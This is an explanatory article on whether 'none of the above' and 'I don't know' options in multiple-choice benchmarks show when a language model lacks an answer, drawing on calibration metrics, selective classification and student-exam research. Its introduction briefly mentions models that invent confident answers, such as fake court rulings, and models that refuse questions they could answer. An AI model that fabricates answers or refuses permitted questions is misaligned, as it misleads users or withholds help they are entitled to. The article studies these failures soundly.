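# Can abstention options measure calibration? Whether "none of the above" tests reveal when a model does not know the answer

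## Calibration, abstention and multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, used to measure what a language model can do. For each question, one answer counts as correct (the keyed option) and the others count as wrong (the distractors). Some benchmarks add a choice such as "none of the above", "unknown" or "I don't know", and researchers often treat the rate at which a model picks it as a sign that the model can identify questions it can't answer correctly.

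| Form | "Which element has atomic number 74?" | Keyed option |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (A) tantalum (B) tungsten (C) rhenium (D) osmium | B |
| With "none of the above" | (A) tantalum (B) osmium (C) rhenium (D) none of the above | D |
| With "I don't know" | (A) tantalum (B) tungsten (C) rhenium (D) osmium (E) I don't know | B |

In the "none of the above" version, the test writer has removed tungsten, so D, "none of the above", is the correct answer. If the writer had removed osmium instead, D would be a distractor. No fact about the elements makes "I don't know" correct, so the tester has to decide how much credit to give it. A model that knows the periodic table well should pick "none of the above" here and never "I don't know".

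In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that when a model abstains, meaning it declines to give a substantive answer, the abstention is faithful to its uncertainty. They say earlier research on abstention usually made this assumption and took an output of "Unknown" as a good sign. That reading is close to inferring that a model that picks the extra option on a multiple-choice test knew that it did not know the answer.

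Some researchers still interpret abstention as a sign that a model knows it lacks the answer. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) built a benchmark of 400 questions, half of them about facts from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the tested models' training data ended, as far as the researchers could tell. Every question has a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". If a model without a search tool picks that option on a news question, the response is labelled "aware"; if it gives a wrong answer, the label is "unaware". A model that has a search tool but picks the fifth option without searching is also labelled "unaware", because an agent with a tool should act on the gap in its knowledge. The same choice can therefore get opposite labels depending on whether the model could have searched. This is a reasonable way to grade conduct,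 but it makes the label a poor guide to the probability the model gave its best answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan acknowledge that the commercial interfaces they used expose actions and not calibrated confidence, and they call their scores behavioural proxies.

The question matters in practice because language models sometimes hallucinate, giving fluent but invented answers. An invented answer does the most harm when the model could have declined and the user could have looked elsewhere. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give fabricated court decisions and incorrect drug dosages as examples, and argue that the lack of any warning is more dangerous than the error itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, likewise consider low-confidence answers to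 high-stakes questions usually more harmful than refusals. If a benchmark counted a habit of picking "I don't know" as self-knowledge, its results could mislead in either direction. The model might abstain on the test but invent answers in use, or it might refuse questions that it could have answered.

### Calibration and discrimination

"Knowing what one does not know" runs together two properties of a model's confidence, where confidence means the model's probability that its answer is right. Calibration is agreement between those probabilities and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

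$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. This is a property of a whole set of answers. No single response is calibrated or miscalibrated, and so no single pick of "I don't know" can be either.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions and each get seven right. Model X reports 70% confidence on all ten. It is perfectly calibrated, since seven in ten of its 70% answers are right, but its confidence gives no hint as to which three are wrong. Model Y reports 95% on its seven right answers and 85% on its three wrong ones. Anyone who saw the two numbers side by side could pick out the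 errors without fail, yet taken at face value the numbers are badly off, because answers given at 85% are never right. (Ten questions are far too few to estimate calibration in practice; they are enough to do the arithmetic.)

Researchers summarise these properties with a few standard scores. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

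$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, out of $M$ bins and $n$ answers. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

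$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip would win half the time, so a useless signal scores 0.5. Higher scores are better for AUROC, and lower scores are better for ECE and Brier.

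| | Confidence when right (7) | Confidence when wrong (3) | ECE, ten equal bins | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model Y | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |

The Brier scores are almost equal, although the models fail in opposite ways. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into parts for calibration, resolution (how much accuracy differs across confidence levels) and the uncertainty of the outcomes. Model X's 0.21 comes entirely from outcome uncertainty, because its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, while Model Y's 0.22 comes entirely from miscalibration. The Brier score alone does not show this difference, which matters for abstention.

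ECE has weaknesses of its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can lower its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as Model X does. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five equal bins instead of ten, Model Y's answers at 85% and 95% confidence fall into one bin, which has an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 70%, and the ECE drops from 0.29 to 0.22.

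Comparisons between models need further care because both ECE and the Brier score change with accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives the same confidence $q$ to every answer and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its ECE is $|a - q|$ and its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$. If two models both report 90% confidence in every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10 and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although neither model varies its confidence between answers.

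### Coverage and selective accuracy

Once a model may decline, accuracy over all the questions no longer describes its record. The usual replacement is a pair of numbers: coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those it chose to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the formal version. They combine a classifier $f$, which produces an answer, with a selection function $g$, which equals 1 when the system gives that answer and 0 when it outputs "don't know". Over $n$ questions,

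$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)},$$

with $y_i$ again 1 for a right answer. (They work with selective risk, which for plain right-or-wrong scoring is one minus selective accuracy.) The simplest selection function compares confidence with a threshold, answering above it and abstaining below. Raising the threshold normally lowers coverage, and if the confidence signal is any good it raises selective accuracy.

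With a threshold of 90%, Model Y answers seven of the ten questions and gets all seven right, for a coverage of 70% and a selective accuracy of 100%. No threshold helps Model X, because it answers everything at 70% or below and nothing above that. Abstention can therefore eliminate Model Y's errors even though it is badly calibrated, but is no use for Model X, which is perfectly calibrated. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the general point that, for their purpose, a confidence signal needs to rank answers coherently but need not supply true probabilities.

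Calibration matters again when someone else sets the threshold. If Model Y were told to answer only when it is more than 80% sure, it would answer all ten questions and get three wrong, because its 85% confidence overstates how often it is right. A tester with a set of marked answers could find that 90% is a better threshold and use that instead. Changing the threshold cannot fix Model X, which is equally confident in every answer. The best threshold depends on the points given for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

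This framework differs in practice from a test with an "I don't know" option. Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a classifier whose confidence is recorded and build the selection function themselves. On the multiple-choice test, the model returns a single letter, which either gives its answer or shows that it abstained. The tester doesn't see the model's confidence or the threshold for abstaining, if there was one.

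### Reading a model's confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list hedging and refusing to answer among the ways models signal confidence, and users do interpret them that way. But a researcher who uses refusal as the measure of confidence has assumed that a refusal indicates low confidence. Testing that assumption requires a separate measure of confidence.

The most direct method uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher can end the prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Letters are convenient because each is usually one token. Free-form answers are harder to handle. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) observes that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer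 but have different probabilities.

Even this readout requires a choice about how to calculate confidence. Suppose the model puts probability 0.30 on B, 0.20 on the other three letters together, and 0.50 on words such as "The" that could start a sentence. The raw confidence in B is 0.30, but dividing it by the total for the four letters gives 0.60. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, warn that researchers use the same name for calibration error computed from either version. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the letter probabilities at the first position are the wrong ones to use, because they come before the reasoning that determines the answer. Token probabilities are also available only when the provider discloses them; *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that do.

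An extra option also changes the letter probabilities. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.40, tungsten can have at most 0.60, even in a model that would give it 0.90 when forced to choose an element. Kumaran and colleagues therefore first pose each question with four substantive options and record the confidence, then pose it again with a fifth option for abstaining. Normalised letter probabilities add up to one whether or not any listed answer is right, so they measure how a model weighs the options against one another. Kadavath and colleagues tried using "none of the above" to test whether a model can judge each option on its own.

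A researcher can also ask the model how sure it is. Karmakar and Chatterjee ask in a follow-up call, once for a decimal between 0 and 1 and once, in different wording, for a percentage. Kumaran and colleagues show the model its earlier answer and have it choose among ten verbal classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the timing of the request matters, because the model can draw on its reasoning only if it states its confidence afterwards. Stated confidence works with almost any model and task, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that it conflates whether the model is internally uncertain with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

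In P(True), a method introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, the researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, say "tungsten", asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of the token for "True". The model itself normally produced the proposed answer earlier, though it usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's. In a variant, the prompt also lists several other answers that the model sampled for the same question, for comparison. P(True) judges one answer at a time, so a model can in principle give a low value to every option on a list, which is impossible with normalised letter probabilities because they must sum to one. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) applies the method across languages and reports accuracy, discrimination and calibration separately.

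P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's predicted chance of answering a given question correctly, made before it has produced any answer. To train a model to make this prediction, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from it for each question and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then trained the model, with an added output, to predict the label from the question alone. The target is the fraction of the model's own answers that are correct.

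That target is close to, but not the same as, what people mean by knowing whether one knows. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn how hard questions are in general and score well without any access to its own knowledge. They also credit the researcher Owain Evans with a problematic example. If a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 picked numbers at random, it would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) would be about 0.75 even though it knew nothing. Multiple-choice tests have a milder form of the same problem, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

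## What "none of the above", "cannot be determined" and "I don't know" each assert

A respondent who chooses "none of the above" on a multiple-choice test asserts that no other option is correct. Choosing "cannot be determined" asserts that the available information does not settle the answer, and choosing "I don't know" asserts that the respondent does not know it. Researchers who count all three as abstention are grouping together claims that are true under different conditions.

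In one puzzle, Anna and Carl are both taller than Ben, and the question is whether Anna or Carl is taller. The options are "Anna", "Carl", "they are the same height" and "cannot be determined". The last is correct because the two facts are consistent with each of the other options, and a good reasoner will pick it with close to full confidence. "None of the above" in its place would be false, because one of the first three options must be true. A friend of Anna and Carl may well know which one, so "cannot be determined" always refers to some body of information, here the two facts in the puzzle.

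For the question about atomic number 74, "none of the above" is true only if tungsten is not listed. "Cannot be determined" is false either way, because chemists know the answer. Whether "I don't know" is true depends on the reader.

| Option | True when | Same for every answerer? | Can the test writer change it by editing the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | No other listed option is correct | Yes | Yes |
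| Cannot be determined | The available information does not settle the answer | Yes, if they share the information | No |
| I don't know | The answerer lacks the answer | No | Rarely, for instance if the list jogs the answerer's memory |

Saying "cannot be determined" takes more knowledge than saying "I don't know". If the available information does not settle a question, nobody who relies on that information knows the answer, but a person can fail to know the answer even when the information does settle it. A reader who cannot name element 74, for example, would need to know something about the state of chemistry to say that nobody can.

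Success on questions that nobody can answer is weak evidence that a model will notice gaps in its own knowledge, because recognising that a question has no findable answer is a different skill. Such questions make up much of AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline. If a model picks "cannot be determined" when asked how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, it has shown that it understands the limits of historical records, which is knowledge about the world. The same model might still invent an answer when asked for a well-documented fact that it never learned.

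The wording of an option can make it unclear whether the option describes the question or the answerer's knowledge. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's fifth option, "Not enough information to answer", reads most naturally as a remark about the question. But their news questions had answers that anyone could have found in a newspaper, so a model that took the option literally could reject it as false no matter how little it knew about the news.

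### From picking the option to knowing that one does not know

"None of the above" is the option furthest from a report of ignorance, yet a high rate of picking it is easily taken as one. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. The model picked "none of the above" in response to this question and this list, and not out of a general leaning towards the option.
2. It picked the option because it believed that every other listed answer was wrong.
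3. It believed they were wrong because it had no answer of its own.
4. It was aware that it had no answer.

Each step can fail while the recorded response stays the same.

An option prior is a general tendency to pick or avoid an option because of its wording, label or position. If a model has one for "none of the above", we can learn little from its picks about how it judged any particular question. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes some of language models' answers to a bias towards particular option letters. A tester can't rule out an option prior from the pick alone, but can check for one by moving the option, rewording it or adding it to questions the model finds easy.

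### The case of total ignorance

The step from picking the option to believing it fails most clearly for an answerer who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a question has three substantive options and "none of the above", a right answer earns a point, and a wrong one costs nothing. Let $r$ be the probability that the right answer is missing from the list. The answerer has no reason to prefer any of the three substantive options, so the remaining probability divides equally among them:

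$$P(\text{each listed answer}) = \frac{1-r}{3}, \qquad P(\text{none of the above}) = r$$

"None of the above" is the better guess when $r > (1-r)/3$, which simplifies to $r > 1/4$.

| Chance that the answer is missing ($r$) | Each listed answer | "None of the above" | Best choice | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Any listed answer | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No difference | 25% |
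| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | "None of the above" | 50% |

The answerer is equally ignorant in every row. It is also calibrated in every row, provided that $r$ matches how often the test-maker leaves the answer out. At $r = 0.5$, for example, it gives "none of the above" a probability of 50% and is right half the time. It never picks the option at $r = 0.1$ and always picks it at $r = 0.5$, only because its belief about the test-maker has changed. Someone who took the pick rate as a measure of self-knowledge would wrongly call the answerer overconfident on the first test and modest on the second.

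An answerer can also pick "none of the above" without believing it. When $r$ is 0.31, each of the three listed answers has a probability of 0.23, so "none of the above" is the best guess even though the answerer thinks it 69% likely that the right answer is on the list.

With $m$ substantive options the break-even point is $1/(m+1)$, and in several published tests "none of the above" is correct at exactly that rate. Elhady and colleagues take a question with $N$ options, drop one at random and add "none of the above". The right answer is then missing one time in $N$, and since $N-1$ substantive options remain, the break-even point is also $1/N$. Pachai's *Evaluating the use of ‘none of the above’ in multiple choice testing* describes a psychology exam in which each student met four questions containing the option, each with three substantive answers, and it was correct in one of the four.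 In the online experiments in Little's *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?* (2023), it was correct in 3 of 15 questions with four substantive options each, which matches the break-even point of one in five. On tests like these, an answerer who knows nothing about the subject but knows how the test was built has no reason to pick or avoid "none of the above". Its choices will look like a policy on abstention, even though they may be random.

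Test-takers seldom know how the tester built the test, so they estimate $r$ from other sources. One college student in Little's first experiment reported choosing "none of the above" when they did not know the answer, and added that teachers sometimes include it only when it is correct. This student recognized that they did not know, as the inference requires, but chose that option because of what they believed about teachers. A student who was equally aware of not knowing but considered the option filler would have guessed one of the others.

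The same consideration applies to an experiment by Blendermann, Little and Gray (2020), in which "none of the above" was correct half the time it appeared and participants still avoided it. In a footnote, Little suggests that they may have avoided it because a correct "none of the above" was unrealistically common. Participants who had noticed how common it was should have picked it more often, so this explanation works only if they carried over expectations from ordinary classroom tests. Language models may also carry over expectations from exam questions in their training data. The prompt can shape their expectations too. Elhady and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, so most prompts include at least one where "none of the above" is correct.

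Ruling out one or two wrong answers does not change which choice is best, because the probabilities of the remaining options rise in proportion. At $r = 0.1$, ruling out one listed answer leaves the other two at 0.43 each and "none of the above" at 0.14. "None of the above" becomes certain only when the answerer has ruled out all three. Someone who knows the atomic numbers of oxygen, iron and gold can reject all of them for number 74 without being able to name tungsten. That person doesn't know the answer, and may well be aware of that, but picks "none of the above" because of what they know about the three listed elements.

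### Knowing the answer, or wrongly believing one

The remaining steps of the inference are that the model has no answer and knows it has none. "None of the above" exists to test the case where an answerer knows that element 74 is tungsten, sees that tungsten is not listed, and picks the option because they know the answer.

The awareness step fails when the answerer is confident in a wrong answer. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and sees a list of Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane, will pick "none of the above". The response is correct because the actual capital, Canberra, is also missing. The person earns the point without realizing that they don't know the capital, and a calibration score would record a confident right answer. If Sydney had been on the list, the same person would have picked it and lost the point.

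| What the answerer believes | List: Canberra, Perth, Brisbane | List: Melbourne, Perth, Brisbane |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it is Canberra | Picks Canberra: right | Picks "none of the above": right |
| Has no idea, and puts $r$ below 0.25 | Guesses a city: right one time in three | Guesses a city: wrong |
| Has no idea, and puts $r$ above 0.25 | Picks "none of the above": wrong | Picks "none of the above": right |
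| Is sure it is Sydney | Picks "none of the above": wrong | Picks "none of the above": right |

When the right answer is missing, a test-taker who knows it, one who is misinformed and one who has no idea all give the same response and earn the same point, but only the one with no idea fits the description "knows that it does not know". Pachai asks whether students who correctly pick the option know the right answer, and proposes offering them a bonus for writing it in. That would sort the responses well, because the knowledgeable student would write Canberra, the misinformed one would write Sydney, and the one with no idea would guess or leave a blank. The same follow-up would work for a language model, but it would make part of the test open-ended.

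All of this assumes that the question has one exactly correct answer. Many questions instead ask for the best of several partly acceptable answers, and if the test writer removes the best, the second-best becomes the best one left. Elhady and colleagues don't alter these questions, because "none of the above" would then count as correct even though a defensible answer remained. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give the example of a question about an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo", the stage just before, looks close enough to pick, and a model that picks it may still be able to identify "fetus" as the proper word. They exclude questions whose options form a progression like this one. A model may therefore fail to pick "none of the above" because it interprets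 "which is correct?" as "which comes closest?".

### What research on student exams has found

Teachers and psychologists argued about "none of the above" for decades before anyone used it to test language models. They studied whether the option makes questions harder and whether it makes tests worse.

Item discrimination is how well a single question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. (This is different from the discrimination of a confidence signal.) A common version takes the top and bottom 27% of test-takers by total score and computes

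$$D = \frac{U - L}{N},$$

where $U$ and $L$ are the numbers in the top and bottom groups who got the question right, and $N$ is the size of each group. If 24 of the top 27 and 12 of the bottom 27 are right, $D$ is 0.44. Tam and colleagues treat values above 0.20 as acceptable.

Reliability is how consistently a test's questions measure the same thing. For right-or-wrong questions the usual estimate is KR-20:

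$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{V - (v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k)}{V}$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $V$ is the variance of total scores, and $v_i$ is the variance of scores on question $i$, which equals the share of test-takers who get it right times the share who get it wrong. If people who get one question right also tend to get the others right, total scores spread out and KR-20 rises towards 1.

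The clearest finding is that the effect of "none of the above" on difficulty depends on whether it is the right answer. Tam and colleagues report that average scores in an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was correct. *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests* (Pachai, DiBattista and Kim, 2015) describes an experiment in a first-year psychology course, where the option replaced the right answer and each distractor in turn across different versions of the exam. Questions became harder only when it replaced the right answer, and it drew strong and weak students towards the distractors equally. Little summarises a study of 20 college-level tests by Frary (1991), which found that questions with the option were only slightly harder on average.

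Little's four experiments used "none of the above" mainly as a distractor and found no effect on scores. Average scores with and without the option were 53% and 56% in the first experiment, 64% and 68% in the second, and identical in both classroom experiments. Participants also rated their confidence after each question, from 10 ("totally a guess") to 50 ("know"), and these ratings did not differ significantly either. At the end, however, they rated their overall confidence lower for questions with the option, for example 26.5 against 31.7 in the first experiment. They believed the option had made them less confident, although their ratings after each question showed no such effect.

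Her classroom experiments also included one question for which "none of the above" was correct and the distractors were especially tempting. Only 22% of students got it right in one class and 7% in the other. Their average confidence on it was 37.8 and 31.2, close to the averages of 34.9 and 33.3 on the other questions with the option. One question is weak evidence, but here students rarely picked the option and were about as confident as usual in their wrong answers. By contrast, in the experiment by Blendermann, Little and Gray, people answered more questions correctly when they had to recall the answer unaided than when they had to pick a correct "none of the above", so some avoided the option on questions they could have answered.

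Results on item discrimination are less consistent, though most studies find little change. Tam and colleagues cite Rich and Johanson's work as evidence that "none of the above" can improve discrimination, but the discrimination figures they report are nearly equal, at 0.584 without the option and 0.581 with it. Reliability (KR-20) was 0.828 without it and 0.865 with it. In *A Comparison of Item Difficulty and Item Discrimination of Multiple-Choice Items*, Tollefson and Chen (1986) compared parallel questions on measurement, statistical terms and synonyms. They concluded that questions are harder, but not necessarily more discriminating, when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* compared three versions of a test among 128 students and also reports greater difficulty and no significant effect on discrimination or reliability. Kingston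 and a co-author found no significant difference in either measure for mathematics questions. Pachai and colleagues found a loss of discrimination only when "none of the above" replaced the most effective distractors.

*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* offers a theoretical explanation for the disagreements. In its model of idealised tests that mix both formats, ordinary questions, those without the option, discriminate better except where they are in the minority. This makes sense because discrimination compares a question with the total score, and the more common format contributes most to that total. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one used a larger share of questions with the option.

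These results are evidence against treating the option as a sign of ignorance. Pachai and colleagues found that discrimination did not change when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, so the students who correctly picked it tended to be those who did well on the rest of the exam.

Whether to use "none of the above" has never been settled. Gross (1994), quoted by Pachai, objected that when the option is correct it "rewards examinees with serious knowledge deficiencies or misinformation", as in the Sydney example. In a review by Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), 48% of textbook authors agreed that test writers should avoid it. The three reviewers themselves defended its use by experienced writers but advised novices to avoid it, and Frary also thought caution was enough. The case for the option is strongest in questions that require a calculation, where it checks whether the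 student has the answer. If the question is 17 × 24 and the numbers listed are 398, 418 and 428, a student can't work backwards from the list or settle for the nearest number, and one who gets 408 can confidently pick "none of the above".

### "I don't know" on student exams

Some exams also let students answer "don't know". Medical schools in several countries give "progress tests", which students at every stage of training take at regular intervals, so beginners see many questions they can't yet answer. The tests use formula scoring, which deducts points for wrong answers and gives zero for "don't know".

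Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, tested what a "don't know" option measures by giving 337 radiology residents in the Netherlands two comparable sets of 100 true-or-false questions. Only the first set offered "don't know" and deducted a point for each error. The residents chose "don't know" for more than a quarter of the questions in that set. After controlling for length of training, gender and test version, scores on the second set explained 27% of the variation in scores on the first. Use of "don't know" and its interaction with gender explained a further 8%. Residents who used the option more scored lower than others with similar knowledge, which the researchers attribute to caution about risk.

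That interpretation is plausible, but the 8% may overstate the role of caution. The second half was a noisy measure of knowledge, with an average reliability of 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the half with the option. Some of what looks like caution may therefore be ignorance that the second half did not detect. The difference in reliability also supports offering the option, since the option removes some of the luck of guessing.

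Other papers also suggest that people often choose "I don't know" when they have partial knowledge. *The progress test of medicine* describes a Dutch trial in which students got a higher percentage of questions right when asked to mark the answer they thought most correct, even if they did not know, than under formula scoring. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* says that cautious students tend to choose "I don't know" even when they have partial knowledge, while bolder students attempt more answers. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, on tests of autism knowledge, raises the same worry about people who can confidently eliminate one or two answers but not the rest. Two students who are each 60% sure of an answer can therefore respond differently, one with the answer and the other with "I don't know", and both may be answering honestly.

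## What a decision to abstain reveals about a probability

Whether a student who is 60% sure of an answer should give it or choose "I don't know" depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the student's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)L = (1+L)p - L,$$

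which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, $t$. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 0.5, so the student should answer. A penalty of 3 points raises it to 0.75, so the student should abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to check whether language models act on the confidence they report.

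A tester can create the same threshold by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" earns $t$, then answering earns $p$ on average and is worthwhile when $p > t$. The matching penalty in the other version is

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty version's scores of 1, 0 and $-L$ become 1, $t$ and 0 when multiplied by $1-t$ and then increased by $t$, so the two versions always rank models the same way. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives results on both scales because the possible gain over constant abstention on the reward scale shrinks as $t$ rises. At $t = 0.9$, a model that gets everything right beats one that always abstains by only 0.1 points per question.

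| Penalty for a wrong answer ($L$) | Equivalent reward for abstaining, and threshold ($t$) | Expected score for answering when 60% sure (penalty version) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. (The September 2025 version of their paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

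The choice hardly matters near the threshold. The expected loss from a wrong choice is $(1+L)\,|p - t|$, so with a penalty of 3 points, answering when 74% sure loses 0.04 points on average and answering when 40% sure loses 1.4. Counting how often a model departs from the rule gives these two mistakes equal weight.

The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for when a machine should reject a character instead of naming it. In a common version, the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection, so the machine should reject when its most probable reading has a probability below $1-c$. Chow assumed that the machine had the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with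 Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

On exams that offer "don't know", a common formula-scoring penalty for a wrong answer is $1/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of options. Under the rule, this puts the threshold for answering at $1/k$. The most probable option always has a probability of at least $1/k$, so a student who wants the highest expected score never needs "don't know". The Dutch radiology residents faced true-or-false questions with a one-point penalty, which put their threshold at 0.5. They could never expect to gain from choosing "don't know", so their frequent use of it fits the explanation that they were being cautious.

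### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This makes $L = 0$ and the threshold 0, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and an answer with no chance has the same score. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

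Even a perfectly calibrated model may never abstain if wrong answers carry no penalty. Suppose it is 30% sure of its best answer on each of 50 questions, and each correct answer earns one point. It can expect 15 points for answering them all and none for abstaining. If it answers them all, it will get about 35 wrong, which matches its 30% confidence. A tester who saw only that it never picked "I don't know" might call it overconfident, but the model did what the scoring rewards.

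A model usually doesn't know how the tester will score it and has no particular reason to maximise points, which makes its abstentions harder to interpret. If nobody states a penalty, its choice may depend on a habit from training, a guess about what the user wants, or the wording of the option.

### One abstention rate fits many models

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model's best answer has a 0.9 chance of being right on 60 of them and a 0.4 chance on the other 40, so it would get 70 right on average if it had to answer every question. The table compares four models that would all give the same answers but differ in their confidence or threshold.

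| Model | Confidence on the 60 | Confidence on the 40 | Threshold | Abstentions | Selective accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 40 | 90% | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 40 | 90% | 0.19 |
| Calibrated, low threshold | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Calibrated, high threshold | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 100 | None answered | 0 |

The overconfident model's calibration error is

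$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.99| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.74| = 0.054 + 0.136 = 0.19.$$

It abstains on exactly the same 40 questions as the calibrated model with the same threshold, so their responses on this test cannot distinguish them. The three calibrated models, however, abstain on 40, none and all of the questions. The abstention rate alone therefore does not show whether a model is calibrated.

A decision to answer or abstain shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A tester who sees only the decision therefore loses most of the evidence needed to measure calibration.

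The abstention rate doesn't measure discrimination either. A model that abstained on 40 questions picked at random would have the same rate as the first two models, but would be right on only about 70% of the rest. To detect this, a tester has to compare selective accuracy with accuracy when the model must answer everything.

A tester who has marked answers and knows the threshold $t$ can partly check a model's calibration. If the model is calibrated and applies the threshold, its accuracy should be above $t$ on the questions it answers and no higher than $t$ on those it declines, apart from chance variation. A clear failure shows that the model is miscalibrated or isn't applying the threshold, but not which. A pass is weaker evidence, since the overconfident model passes at a threshold of 0.75 with 90% accuracy on the questions it answers and 40% on those it declines. The check also requires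 an answer to each declined question. Moon gets one by asking again with an instruction never to abstain, but a model's answer can change between prompts.

### What decisions at many thresholds add

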